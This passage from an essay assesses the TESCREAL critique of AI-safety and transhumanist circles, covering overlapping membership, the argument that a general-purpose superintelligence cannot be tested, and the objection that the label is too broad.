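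The overlap in people is real. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Ough places him, Yudkowsky, Drexler and Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg among the Extropians. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, goes further, calling effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". Shared membership can't establish that claim, because it is about what the movement's leaders intend.

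Even if the whole family history is correct, it doesn't refute any argument about superintelligence. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced statistical regression, and people don't reject regression because of him. Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on the history. As Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the argument concerns systems with "undefined" applications. Engineers can test a bridge or a pacemaker against its purpose, but not a machine that is supposed to do everything. Soares and Fallenstein had also argued that tests alone couldn't justify confidence in a superintelligent machine, so some leading critics of TESCREAL agree on this point with some of the main people they criticise.

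A different objection is that the TESCREAL label covers too much. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether it tells us anything about a loosely connected group of beliefs. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that he had never met a cosmist. The early disputes support this objection, since Hanson, More and Yudkowsky all argued on the Extropians' mailing list and reached very different conclusions about superintelligence. The fear of machines taking control is also older than the Extropians. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about the "dominance of the machine". Researchers had also set out to reproduce human intelligence by 1956, decades before the Extropians.

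Knowing where a group's ideas came from is more useful for explaining what its members paid attention to than for judging whether they were right. People who met because they hoped to live for centuries and redesign their own minds had an obvious reason to ask what a superintelligence might do for them or to them, but that shared interest would not have led them to examine the admissions program at St George's.
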